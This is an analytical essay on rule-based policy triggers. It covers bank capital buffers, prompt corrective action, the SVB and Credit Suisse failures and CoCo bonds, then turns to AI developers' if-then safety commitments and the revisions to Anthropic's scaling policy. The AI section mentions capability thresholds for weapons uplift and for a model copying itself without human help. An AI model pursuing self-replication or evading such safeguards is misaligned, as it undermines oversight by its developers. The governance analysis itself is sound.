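The amount regulators could release in March 2020 varied by country. Sweden cut its buffer from 2.5% to zero to encourage banks to lend. Britain cut its buffer from 1% to zero and canceled an increase to 2% that was due that December. The Czech central bank lowered its buffer to 1% and then, in June, to 0.5%. It kept the rest because it thought banks' surplus capital would cover the losses it expected.

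Most countries had less room. Germany had announced a buffer of only 0.25% in 2019 and withdrew it before it took effect. Of the 58 countries in Edge and Liang's sample, 44 had not used the buffer by the previous May. The Jacques Delors Centre (2021), a research institute in Berlin, says Europe had limited room for such relief when the pandemic arrived. Bank supervisors relaxed other requirements, and EU lawmakers made emergency changes to banking law.

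Following the formula would not have helped much, since the credit-to-GDP gap was negative in many countries from 2015 to 2019. There was also no credit boom for officials to notice. The shock came from a virus, and a buffer that regulators build up only during credit booms will be empty when a crisis has another cause.

The releases seem to have been useful. Banks are often unwilling to let their capital fall below a required level, because investors may take it as a sign of weakness and supervisors may react harshly. Döme and Sigmund cite evidence that banks keep lending more readily in a severe shock when regulators explicitly lower the requirement. But governments also guaranteed loans and supported incomes in 2020, so that year's lending cannot show how well the buffer would work alone in a crisis with large bank losses.

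### Inaction bias and the default

The buffer is especially prone to inaction bias. When credit is growing, a regulator who raises it immediately faces complaints from banks and from politicians who want cheaper loans. The benefit comes only if there is a crisis, perhaps years later and under another regulator. If the buffer works well, the crisis is mild and people may conclude that the buffer was unnecessary.

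Small delays can add up. Suppose raising the buffer causes an official 1 unit of trouble, and the higher buffer then brings the country an expected benefit of 0.1 each quarter. The official gives anything that happens after the present quarter 80% weight. Acting now therefore counts as a loss of 1, while waiting one quarter counts as a loss of 0.88, made up of 0.8 for the postponed trouble and 0.08 for the lost protection. The official waits, then faces the same choice next quarter and waits again. After ten years, the country has lost protection worth 4, which is four times the trouble the official was avoiding.

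This official undervalues the future and wants to avoid personal trouble, unlike the officials in Kydland and Prescott's argument. Better information would not help, but a binding formula would, provided it were good enough to trust.

Many regulators have changed the default by adopting a positive neutral rate, which requires banks to hold some buffer even when risks are neither high nor low. The Basel Committee counted at least 17 countries and territories that had adopted or were adopting one by November 2024, with rates from 0.5% to 2%. *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (ECB/ESRB, 2025) describes another approach, used in Denmark and Norway, of building up the buffer early and gradually without a fixed neutral rate.

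Once such a buffer is in place, it stays there until officials act to change it. It also protects against shocks that nobody can predict. Britain released its buffer in July 2016, after the vote to leave the EU, and again during the pandemic. No measure of credit would have predicted either shock.

### Where the judgment goes

Under the new approach, regulators no longer have to identify a credit boom before they can require any buffer, but they still have to decide what the normal rate should be. Researchers at the European Central Bank estimated a suitable rate for the euro area in two ways. Using past bank losses, they arrived at 1% to 1.5%, depending on how severe a loss the buffer should cover. Using simulated recessions, their estimate was about 1.3%. Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands chose 2%.

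Regulators also have to judge whether times are normal. Spain's central bank classifies risk as low, standard or high using 16 main indicators, other data and its own assessment. The Dutch central bank came closer to a rule for building up the buffer. It committed in principle to reaching 2% in yearly steps of one percentage point, but it would still decide when to start.

Releasing the buffer remains almost entirely a matter of judgment. The Basel Committee reports that countries generally avoid setting precise conditions because they cannot foresee what a future crisis will look like. Neither Spain nor Sweden has an indicator that would force a release. Spain says it would normally release the whole buffer immediately if banks suffered serious losses or an adverse shock. Sweden describes two situations that would justify a cut: a financial shock that threatens banks' ability to lend, and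 an economic shock that makes households and firms need more credit.

Judgment is probably better suited to releasing the buffer than to building it up. The benefits of a release are immediate, so officials have little reason to delay it, and in 2020 they acted within weeks. But they may release the buffer too readily. Hong Kong halved its buffer to 0.5% in October 2024 so that banks could give the economy more support, although it was not having a banking crisis. That may have been sensible, but regulators who use the buffer as ordinary stimulus will have less left for an emergency.

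Inaction bias can also return after a release, when the buffer is at zero and regulators have to vote to rebuild it. Britain announced a return to 1% in December 2021 and to 2% in July 2022, but the 2% rate applied only from July 2023, more than three years after the cut. Some of that delay was deliberate, since banks need notice and regulators had promised not to raise the requirement too soon. Poland says it would in principle wait at least two years before restoring its buffer. A rule that started rebuilding automatically on a fixed date, unless regulators voted to postpone it, would protect against unplanned delay. The Dutch policy of fixed yearly steps is a partial version of such a rule.

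A positive neutral rate can also amount to a higher permanent requirement. Most countries that adopted one did not reduce other requirements in return. The Netherlands did, lowering a separate buffer for its three largest banks in 2020 and later replacing it with the 2% rate. It expected their total requirement to stay about the same. Britain also offset its increase in the rate from 1% to 2%. Such offsets let regulators release more of the capital that banks already hold, but they do not make banks much safer.

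### How banks respond to an increase

A bank facing a higher buffer can raise capital or make fewer loans. *Banks and capital requirements* (Aldasoro, Barth and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), found that banks also insure their existing loans. They buy credit default swaps, contracts in which another firm agrees to pay if a borrower defaults. An insured loan can count as less risky, so the bank needs less capital for it.

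The study matched swap contracts with large loans that groups of banks had made jointly, covering 388 banks and 1,015 borrowers from November 2017 to April 2024. The researchers compared each bank's loans in a given month across similar firms in different countries, some of which had raised their buffers. This rules out explanations that would apply equally to all of a bank's loans, such as a general decision to take less risk.

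A one-point increase in a country's buffer reduced the uninsured share of a loan by about 53 percentage points. A bank that had insured €10 million of a €100 million loan would insure about €63 million after the increase. Banks made most of the change when the higher buffer took effect and a smaller part when regulators announced it. Banks with the most lending in the country responded most strongly.

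The buffer may therefore add less capital than regulators expect. If banks had €400 billion of risk-weighted assets, raising the buffer by one percentage point would require €4 billion of capital. If insurance reduced those assets to €360 billion, the same increase would require €3.6 billion, and the banks would also need less capital for their other requirements.

The policy still has some use, since the banks have passed on some of their risk. But somebody else now bears it, and regulators may not know whether the sellers could pay in a crisis. The effect on the whole banking system is also likely to be much smaller than 53 points suggests, because the study covers large companies whose debt can be insured through an active market. No such market exists for a typical mortgage or a loan to a small shop.

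### The buffer in late 2026

Most of the normal rates that countries had planned in late 2024 were due to be in force by late 2026. The table shows the main ones as the Basel Committee listed them in November 2024. Regulators can set the actual buffer above or below these rates, as Hong Kong had already done.

| Country or territory | Planned normal rate | Due to apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1% | January 2023 |
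| Sweden | 2% | June 2023 |
| Britain | 2% | July 2023 |
| Hong Kong | 1% | April 2024 |
| Netherlands | 2% | May 2024 |
| Ireland | 1.5% | June 2024 |
| South Africa | 1% (proposed) | January 2026 |
| Poland | 2% | September 2026 |
| Spain | 1% | October 2026 |

A normal rate for the buffer does not rule out further increases. The Czech Republic has had a normal rate of 1% since 2019, and its central bank still voted to raise the buffer in June 2026.

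France is not on the Basel Committee's list, but it raised its buffer from 0.5% to 1% at the start of 2024. The French banking federation (FBF 2025) objected that the credit-to-GDP gap had been far below zero for several quarters and that most other indicators were weak too. It warned that higher requirements in a weak economy could make the downturn worse. Banks have an obvious interest in lower requirements, but the complaint shows how they can use a published formula to put pressure on officials who are free to ignore it. Regulators who want a buffer in normal times then have to defend it on other grounds.

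## Mandatory action against weak banks

US regulators have less freedom with a bank that is running out of capital than with the countercyclical buffer, which they can leave at zero indefinitely. A 1991 law specifies what they must do as the bank's capital ratio falls and when they must close it. Congress passed the law after supervisors had let many insolvent lenders stay open.

### Why supervisors waited in the 1980s

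Savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, took short-term deposits and used them to make fixed-rate mortgages of up to 30 years. When interest rates soared around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on their old mortgages, and many became insolvent. Regulators mostly responded with forbearance, lowering the capital requirement and allowing accounting methods that made thrifts look healthier.

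Forbearance is risky because the owners of an insolvent lender have nothing left to lose. Suppose a thrift owes its depositors $100 million and its assets are worth $95 million. If supervisors close it now, the deposit insurance fund loses $5 million and the owners get nothing. If it stays open, the owners can bet everything on a property project. There is a one-in-four chance that the assets grow to $115 million and the owners keep $15 million. Otherwise, the assets shrink to $75 million and the fund loses $25 million. The bet is worth $3.75 million on average to the owners, but it raises the fund's average loss from $5 million to $18.75 million.

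A supervisor who lets the thrift stay open has a one-in-four chance of never having to explain a failure. Closing it angers its owners, who may have friends in Congress. The thrift insurance fund also had too little money to pay for closing all the insolvent thrifts.

Supervisors of ordinary banks were reluctant too. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) found that they preferred to work informally with banks. In about half of 72 cases in which banks were struggling to meet capital standards, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem. GAO's *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996) estimates that the crisis cost the insurance funds more than $125 billion.

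### Prompt corrective action

The 1991 law introduced prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five categories by their capital. The table gives two of the measures regulators use, with thresholds from the current federal regulation, eCFR's *Capital measures and capital category definitions*. The leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its assets, without weighting the assets by risk.

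| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | Few restrictions |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | No dividends that would push the bank into a lower category |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to restore its capital; limits on growth, acquisitions and new branches |
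| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulators must take at least one stronger measure, such as forcing a share sale or merger, or dismissing managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | – | Regulators must normally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank has to pass every test to be in one of the top two categories. A bank with risk-based capital of 11% but a leverage ratio of 3.5% is undercapitalized.

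The law, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, generally gives an undercapitalized bank 45 days to submit a capital restoration plan. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets. Once a bank is significantly undercapitalized, it needs permission to pay bonuses to senior executives.

Regulators can miss the 90-day deadline for closing a bank only if they explain in writing why another course would be better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks, agrees. This extension expires after another 90 days unless they renew it. They must close the bank if its capital is still critically low on average during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first became critically low. They can keep it open after that only if it is solvent and improving in several specified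 ways, and the heads of the bank's regulator and the FDIC both certify that they do not expect it to fail.

These conditions discourage officials from choosing forbearance. The law also requires an inspector general to investigate any failure that causes the insurance fund a large loss, now defined as more than $50 million, and to examine what the supervisors did.

### Losses despite the deadlines

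The rules looked successful for 15 years. GAO reported in 2007 that the number of banks and thrifts classed as undercapitalized or worse fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, but a strong economy was partly responsible.

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracked the 569 banks that became undercapitalized or worse between January 2006 and September 2010, a period that included the financial crisis. By the end of that period, 270 had failed and 223 were still in trouble. Another 46 had merged or closed at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and only 30 were open and healthy.

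All 270 failures cost the fund money, and the median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. For the 25 banks that failed without triggering the rules, the median was 29.1%. When GAO accounted for the banks' financial condition, prompt corrective action seemed to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Losses of this size suggest that the indicator was badly wrong. A bank whose capital is really 2% of its assets can pay all its debts by selling those assets at their stated value. A hurried sale always loses some value, but a loss of more than a quarter means that many of the loans had gone bad long before the bank's accounts showed it. A bank reduces its capital only when it recognizes a loss, and its managers have every reason to hope that a late borrower will recover. Of the 270 failed banks, 40% skipped the "undercapitalized" category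 and fell directly into one of the two below it.

This comparison probably understates the benefits of the law, because it covers only banks that failed. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay above the thresholds, and the comparison leaves out any bank that survived for this reason. The officials also said the 90-day deadline gives buyers time to examine a failing bank, which leads to higher bids.

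Supervisors often knew about the problems well before the capital ratio fell. GAO found that 82.5% of 252 failed banks had been on a watch list in the two years before they failed, typically for 631 days. But among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and mid-2009, half faced no enforcement action until their last 180 days. Supervisors acted sooner in later failures. The Federal Reserve's inspector general also found that regulators had applied the mandatory rules appropriately but that rules based on capital had inherent limits (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011).

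GAO tested whether other indicators would have helped, such as overdue loans, earnings and assets that can be sold quickly. Using data from early 2008, it estimated a 20% chance of failure within a year for the banks that later failed without triggering the rules, compared with 3% for healthy banks. A 20% score is a useful warning that could justify a ban on rapid growth but not a closure, because four out of five banks with that score will survive the year if the estimate is right.

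### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups, grew from about $50 billion of assets in 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low.

When rates rise, old bonds lose value. A ten-year bond that cost $100 and pays 1.5% a year is worth about $76 if new bonds pay 4.5%. Under accounting rules, however, a bank that intends to hold the bond until it matures can keep valuing it at $100. SVB had done this with nearly half its assets.

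At the end of 2022, SVB reported capital of $15.5 billion and assets of about $209 billion, a ratio of 7.4%. Subtracting its unrecognized losses on these bonds, about $15 billion, would have left capital of roughly 0.2% of assets, far below the 2% threshold for closing a bank. But SVB was strong by the official measures. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) notes that the main capital ratio of SVB's parent company was 12%, higher than the average for banks of similar size.

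On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. According to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), customers asked to withdraw $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits. They asked to withdraw $100 billion on March 10, and California's regulator closed the bank that day, before prompt corrective action had ever applied to it.

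Examiners could have acted without a trigger. They had criticized SVB's risk management and its plans for meeting withdrawals since 2018, but they did not lower its overall rating until August 2022. The Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action that July and had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later. In the *Executive Summary* of its own review, the Federal Reserve blames, among other things, an approach that emphasized reaching consensus and gathering more evidence while the bank deteriorated.

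The 1991 law also lets regulators treat a bank with unsafe practices as if it were in a lower capital category. But they could have moved SVB only from "well capitalized" to "adequately capitalized", which would have changed little.

One remedy would be to value all bonds at market prices when calculating capital. That would have identified SVB as weak, but it could also have caused false alarms, since US banks together had about $620 billion of unrecognized losses on securities at the end of 2022 and most of them survived. A bank can wait for its bonds to mature if its depositors don't withdraw their money, but SVB could not wait because about 94% of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit. A trigger based on both unrecognized losses and uninsured deposits would probably have been more accurate than one based on either alone.

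### The systemic risk exception

The 1991 law also requires the FDIC to handle a bank failure in the way that costs the insurance fund least. The FDIC may not protect uninsured depositors if that would increase the fund's losses. A systemic risk exception lifts both rules if following them would seriously harm the economy or financial stability.

Two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve Board must recommend the exception, and the Treasury secretary must approve it after consulting the president. The FDIC then has to recover the cost from the banking industry, and GAO reviews the decision.

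In March 2023, the process took about two days. Both boards voted unanimously, and on March 12 the Treasury secretary approved the exception for SVB and for Signature Bank, a New York bank that had failed that day. According to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), officials expected that losses for uninsured depositors would lead to runs on other banks, leave businesses unable to pay their staff, and make loans scarcer. Several banks were already struggling to meet withdrawals.

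GAO concluded that protecting the depositors probably helped prevent further instability. Withdrawals from smaller banks slowed within a week and soon stabilized. But the Federal Reserve announced an emergency lending program on the same day as the depositor protection, so nobody can separate the effects of the two.

The requirement for several approvals did not restrain anyone, because all the officials saw the same emergency and had the same reason to end it. The requirement works better as a safeguard against one agency favoring one bank. Large depositors at other banks now have less reason to check whether their banks are sound.

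### Credit Suisse and the plan nobody used

After years of scandals and losses, customers withdrew well over 100 billion Swiss francs from Credit Suisse in late 2022. A new run began in March 2023, days after SVB failed. Credit Suisse's main capital ratio was about 14%.

Regulators had spent a decade preparing for the failure of such a bank. Under the resolution plan, the Swiss regulator, FINMA, would have wiped out the shareholders and converted more than CHF 50 billion of bonds into shares. Credit Suisse would then have reopened on Monday with new owners and much more capital. FINMA had prepared this option, but on Sunday, March 19, the authorities announced that UBS, a rival bank, would buy Credit Suisse for CHF 3 billion. The state guaranteed up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's possible losses, and the central bank offered very large emergency loans, some with a government guarantee.

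The Swiss authorities gave several reasons for not following the resolution plan for Credit Suisse. Nobody had ever used such a plan on a bank of this size, and the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that following it could have set off an international financial crisis. FINMA doubted that converting bonds would bring customers back, because the bank was losing their trust but was not short of capital on paper. The authorities also had a willing buyer.

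These reasons are plausible, and the merger did stop the run. But the same objections will apply to the next large bank, and any plan has to be used for a first time. Governments had designed such plans to avoid putting public money at risk.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, concluded in October 2023 that the framework behind these plans was still sound, but it listed problems to fix, including the legal difficulty of converting bonds that American investors hold. In December 2024, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry mainly blamed Credit Suisse's leaders and credited the authorities with preventing a global crisis. It also criticized FINMA for relaxing a capital rule for the group in 2017, a form of forbearance that made its parent bank look stronger for years.

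### Bonds that absorb losses

FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write down its additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds to zero as part of the rescue. Borel & Barbey's *The Swiss Federal Administrative Court has annulled FINMA's decision on Credit Suisse* (2025) puts their value at CHF 16.5 billion. Shareholders, who normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, received UBS shares worth CHF 3 billion.

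AT1 bonds are a kind of contingent convertible bond, or CoCo. They pay interest like other bonds, but when a trigger fires, they either turn into shares or lose some or all of their value. The bank then owes less, so its capital rises just when it needs more. In principle, this happens without any decision by officials.

Most CoCos have an accounting trigger, such as a fall in the bank's main capital ratio below 7%. Credit Suisse had a ratio of 14%, so it would have had to report losses of about half its capital before reaching that trigger. Banks publish the ratio only once a quarter, and it is slow to reflect bad loans, as it was in the American failures. A run can also destroy a bank that has not recognized any large loss.

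A share price reacts within seconds, so several economists have proposed using it as the trigger instead. Suresh Sundaresan and Zhenyu Wang pointed out in a 2015 paper that this is circular, because the share price depends on whether investors expect the bonds to convert, and conversion depends on the share price.

Suppose a bank has 10 million shares and $20 million of CoCos, which convert into *m* million new shares if the share price falls to $10 or less. The bank's assets exceed its other debts by *E* million dollars. Each share is worth (*E* − 20)/10 dollars if the bonds do not convert and *E*/(10 + *m*) dollars if they do. A price is consistent with the trigger if it is above $10 without conversion, or at most $10 with it.

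| New shares (*m*) | *E* | Price without conversion | Price with conversion | Consistent prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 130 | $11.00 | $9.29 | Both |
| 2 million | 130 | $11.00 | $10.83 | $11.00 only |
| 1 million | 115 | $9.50 | $10.45 | Neither |
| None (write-down) | 115 | $9.50 | $11.50 | Neither |

With 4 million new shares, conversion is expensive for the existing shareholders. If investors expect it, they value the shares at $9.29, and the bonds convert. If they do not expect it, the price is $11 and the bonds do not convert. The same bank can end up with either price, so a rumor or a speculator might trigger the conversion.

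In the last two rows, conversion benefits shareholders at the bondholders' expense. If investors expect no conversion, the share price is $9.50, which triggers conversion. If they expect conversion, the price rises above the $10 threshold, so the bonds should not convert. No price is consistent with investors' expectations, and trading near the threshold would be chaotic. Bonds that are written down, as Credit Suisse's were, would be especially prone to this problem.

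The problem disappears in the second row because 2 million shares at $10 are worth exactly the $20 million that bondholders give up. Sundaresan and Wang showed that there is a single price only if conversion transfers no value between shareholders and bondholders. This is hard in practice because the market value of the bonds changes every day. Paul Glasserman and Behzad Nouri later argued that continuous trading can also produce a single price when conversion hurts shareholders, so the objection may be weaker for CoCos that dilute them heavily.

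### The courts and the AT1 bonds

Many CoCos also have a third kind of trigger, which depends on officials. Credit Suisse's bonds could become worthless after a "viability event", such as extraordinary government support to keep the bank from failing. FINMA said the rescue met this condition, and the regulator also relied on an emergency ordinance the government had issued that weekend.

About 3,000 investors appealed, in 360 proceedings, according to CDBF (2025), a Swiss center for banking law. On October 1, 2025, the Federal Administrative Court decided the first case against FINMA. JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025) reports that the court found no viability event, because Credit Suisse had enough capital and met its requirements. The court also held that the relevant part of the ordinance was unconstitutional. FINMA (2025) announced an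 appeal to the Federal Supreme Court and stressed that the write-down was part of a package to stabilize the bank.

Other rulings have favored the authorities. In July 2026, a US appeals court rejected a suit by AT1 investors against Switzerland, holding that the country had acted as a regulator and not as a private participant in the market (Corriere del Ticino, *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione*, 2026). The Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue (Feller and Frey, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*, 2026). In October, the same court ruled that the government had lawfully canceled bonuses for the bank's senior managers (*Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut*, 2026). The AT1 case was still pending later that month (Bilanz, *Bundesgericht stützt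 Streichung der CS-Boni*, 2026).

If the 2025 ruling stands, regulators cannot interpret a vague trigger broadly to deal with an emergency. A trigger set at a capital ratio of 7% leaves little to dispute but may take effect too late, while one based on a "viability event" can take effect in time, though investors may still be disputing it in court years later.

### Silent triggers and unused responses

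SVB and Credit Suisse failed within ten days of each other, both with good capital ratios, but the lessons for policy differ. SVB's capital ratio did not reflect the danger, so the mandatory response was never triggered. The authorities knew that Credit Suisse was about to fail and had a response ready, but they chose another one.

A better indicator might have helped with SVB. If the law had required action when a bank combined large bond losses with mostly uninsured deposits, supervisors would have had to act in 2022, when SVB could still have raised capital or found steadier funding. No indicator would have changed the Swiss authorities' decision on Credit Suisse in March 2023. To use the resolution plan, they would have needed more confidence in it or no alternative.

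Removing the alternatives to a plan is difficult because a government can create new ones, as the Swiss authorities did when they wrote part of the legal basis for their rescue over a few days. Practising the plan may do more to make it credible, and so may enough emergency lending to keep the bank open while customers decide whether to trust it. The bank needs such lending because converting its bonds into shares does not raise cash to pay depositors when it reopens.

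SVB also had the second problem. After it failed, the law required officials to use the cheapest method of dealing with it, but they used the exception instead. The law at least allowed this, and Congress had decided in advance who must approve the exception and who must pay for it.

### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

GAO asked Congress in March 2024 to require early action based on indicators other than capital, such as interest rate risk or poor management. It had made a similar recommendation to regulators in 2011. FDIC officials agreed that such triggers could help banks avoid the mistakes of 2023 and would cost little to introduce. But they warned that the indicators that mattered in past crises might not matter in the next one, and that the public might see the triggers as limits on lending. GAO's second report titled *Bank Supervision* (2024), published in November, criticized the Federal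 Reserve for never finishing the early intervention rule that Congress had ordered for large banks in 2010.

Regulators have since moved toward narrower supervision. In October 2025, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed to concentrate enforcement on practices that could cause material financial harm. The next month, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to focus more on material financial risks and less on procedures and paperwork. This focus could have helped with SVB, where the inspector general found that examiners paid too little attention to the effect of rising interest rates. But requiring supervisors to show that harm is likely before they act also gives them a new reason to wait.

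In a rule published in December 2025, regulators also dropped one of the capital thresholds for banks owned by the largest US financial groups. These banks had needed a supplementary leverage ratio of at least 6% to be "well capitalized". The ratio measures capital against assets and some commitments.

In 2025, Senators Bill Hagerty and Angela Alsobrooks proposed insuring up to $10 million in accounts that pay no interest, which many businesses use for payroll, at all but the largest banks. This would make runs like SVB's less likely and reduce the need for the systemic risk exception. It would also permanently give those accounts much of the protection that officials now grant only in an emergency.

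The Swiss government proposed in June 2025 that UBS fully back its foreign subsidiaries with capital at the parent bank, which would require about $26 billion more. It also wants to let FINMA intervene earlier. In October 2025, according to JURIST, the government published rules that define FINMA's powers in a viability event and give AT1 investors priority over shareholders. Australia's regulator decided in December 2024 to phase out AT1 bonds, with banks starting to replace them with other kinds of capital in 2027, partly because it doubted that the bonds would absorb losses early enough to keep a bank out of trouble.

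## If-then commitments on AI capabilities

Congress wrote the capital thresholds for weak banks, and supervisors outside the banks enforce them. AI companies, by contrast, have set triggers for themselves. The company usually chooses the threshold, tests its own model against it, and carries out the response, and it can later change any of these rules.

An if-then commitment is a company's promise that if an AI model reaches a specified capability, the company will have specified safeguards in place or delay its work until they are.

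### From METR's proposal to a general form

In 2023, METR (then ARC Evals), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed that developers publish "responsible scaling policies". Each developer would state how capable a model it could handle with its current protections, and when it would stop to improve those protections. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first such policy that September. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies.

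Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, outlined it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He thought it could appeal to people who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous. Those who expect danger soon would get safeguards soon, while skeptics would expect the commitments to require little more than testing.

Karnofsky also saw that careful companies might stop while careless ones continued. He suggested that early commitments include an escape clause that let a company stop complying if a rival outside the system was close to building a more capable model. He hoped this would not happen soon, because the few companies likely to build the next top models had shown interest in such commitments. But he did not expect voluntary promises to keep companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities for long. He wanted regulation based on whatever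 had worked in practice, and thought it might be possible within about two years.

### One commitment in five parts

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The table sets it beside the first US stock market halt.

| Part | Karnofsky's example | Stock market halt |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | How much a model could help a malicious person with a college education but no relevant expertise to make and release a weapon of mass destruction | One-day fall in the S&P 500 |
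| Threshold | A substantial chance of success, for example more than 10% | 7% |
| Response | Release the model only if users reliably cannot get this help, and store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it; otherwise do neither | Trading stops |
| Switch-off | Any delay ends when the safeguards are ready | After 15 minutes |
| Override | The developer, if a rival without such a commitment is about to overtake it | Nobody in the ordinary course |

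The threshold is a number, but nobody can measure the indicator directly. In the ideal experiment, determined novices would try to make and release a weapon with the model's help, and researchers would compare their results with those of a group that had no model. Researchers use safer substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks with harmless materials, or have a human expert stand in for a future model to learn where advice helps most. Most often they give the model exam questions, which are quick and cheap.

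Exam questions are better at ruling out danger than at establishing it. A model that does badly is unlikely to be a useful adviser, but one that does well might still be little help in a laboratory. Testers can also underestimate a model by prompting it poorly, or overestimate it because it has memorized the answers. Karnofsky therefore recommended a buffer, so that the response begins when tests suggest the capability is near. A buffer causes more false alarms, which matter little if the safeguards impose little burden but matter a lot if the company has to stop work.

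### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version, described the first as a public promise not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model without adequate safeguards. The company grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model was about to reach a threshold and the next level of safeguards was not ready, Anthropic would pause.

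The 2023 policy had a narrow escape clause for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the clause in 2024. According to Williams and Freund, the company could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. It would then have to press the US government to regulate, a light penalty for suspending a rule.

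In May 2025, Anthropic activated the stricter ASL-3 safeguards for its new model, Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant weapons threshold, though it had not established that it had. The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic (2026) later said it had implemented the safeguards at reasonable cost.

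This is the best evidence that the original policy worked. Anthropic had a deadline, built safeguards to meet it, and chose caution when it was unsure. But this response let Anthropic keep selling its model, so the episode did not test whether the company would stop selling it.

Anthropic also changed the trigger during these years. The main changes appear in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and in Williams and Freund's account.

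| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically, only more testing |
| October 2024 | Full tests are due every six months instead of every three |
| May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic drops the implied promise to pause, and a threshold based on automating an entry-level researcher's work |
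| July 8, 2026 | Dramatically faster progress due to AI does not count as crossing the research threshold if the overall pace is steady or slowing |

Each change has a plausible reason. For example, Anthropic found that testing every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests. It also strengthened some provisions. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to demand outside reviews. But most changes to the triggers made a costly response less likely, and the May 2025 change came about a week before the safeguards it affected took effect.

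### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic's promise to keep at least its ASL-3 protections remained unconditional. The strictest security measures, meant to stop governments from stealing models, became recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also replaced its lists of future safeguards with a general requirement that developers make a "strong argument" that their models are safe.

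The first of Anthropic's three main reasons was that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so Anthropic could not show that the risk was low, but these results were not enough to show that it was high. A large laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available.

Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead, American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

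Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, add a fourth reason, which Anthropic had also raised. If crossing a threshold would force a company to pause, its staff have an incentive not to declare it crossed. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a model has crossed it. If the response is a filter that costs $50 million, they may as well install it. If the response is a six-month halt that costs $10 billion, they have a strong reason to ask for another test before declaring the threshold crossed.

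This is a sound argument against letting a company judge whether it has met a trigger when the response would be costly, but it is not a reason to drop the response. A bank's managers have the same incentive to hide bad loans, and Congress dealt with it by having examiners check the accounts.

### A promise that its maker can revise

Critics of the rewrite argue that Anthropic never made a real commitment if it could withdraw the promise when keeping it became difficult. Many people had understood the pause as binding, and Williams and Freund note that the company did not correct them. The governance rules support the critics. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. They don't need an outsider's agreement, and a change can take effect the day they publish it.

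Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledged that giving up the implied promise to pause was its biggest change. According to Williams and Freund, he defends the change by arguing that ASL-3 had already taken great effort, that the highest security standard is currently out of reach, and that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". He had written in 2024 that companies should treat these commitments as experiments.

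Karnofsky's reply explains why the old promise was hard to keep, but it does not fully answer the complaint about trust, because people who took the promise as binding could not have known it was an experiment. Williams and Freund were less troubled than other critics by the loss of the pause commitment, partly because they had never thought Anthropic would carry it out. They concluded that admitting this was better than leaving in place a promise the company would break. They still worried that other companies would weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic's example.

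A revisable promise can have some force if revising it is embarrassing. Anthropic's promise seems to have had some, judging by the ASL-3 safeguards. Some people now trust the company's other promises less, but that penalty was evidently too small to preserve the commitment to pause.

### A threshold crossed in November 2026

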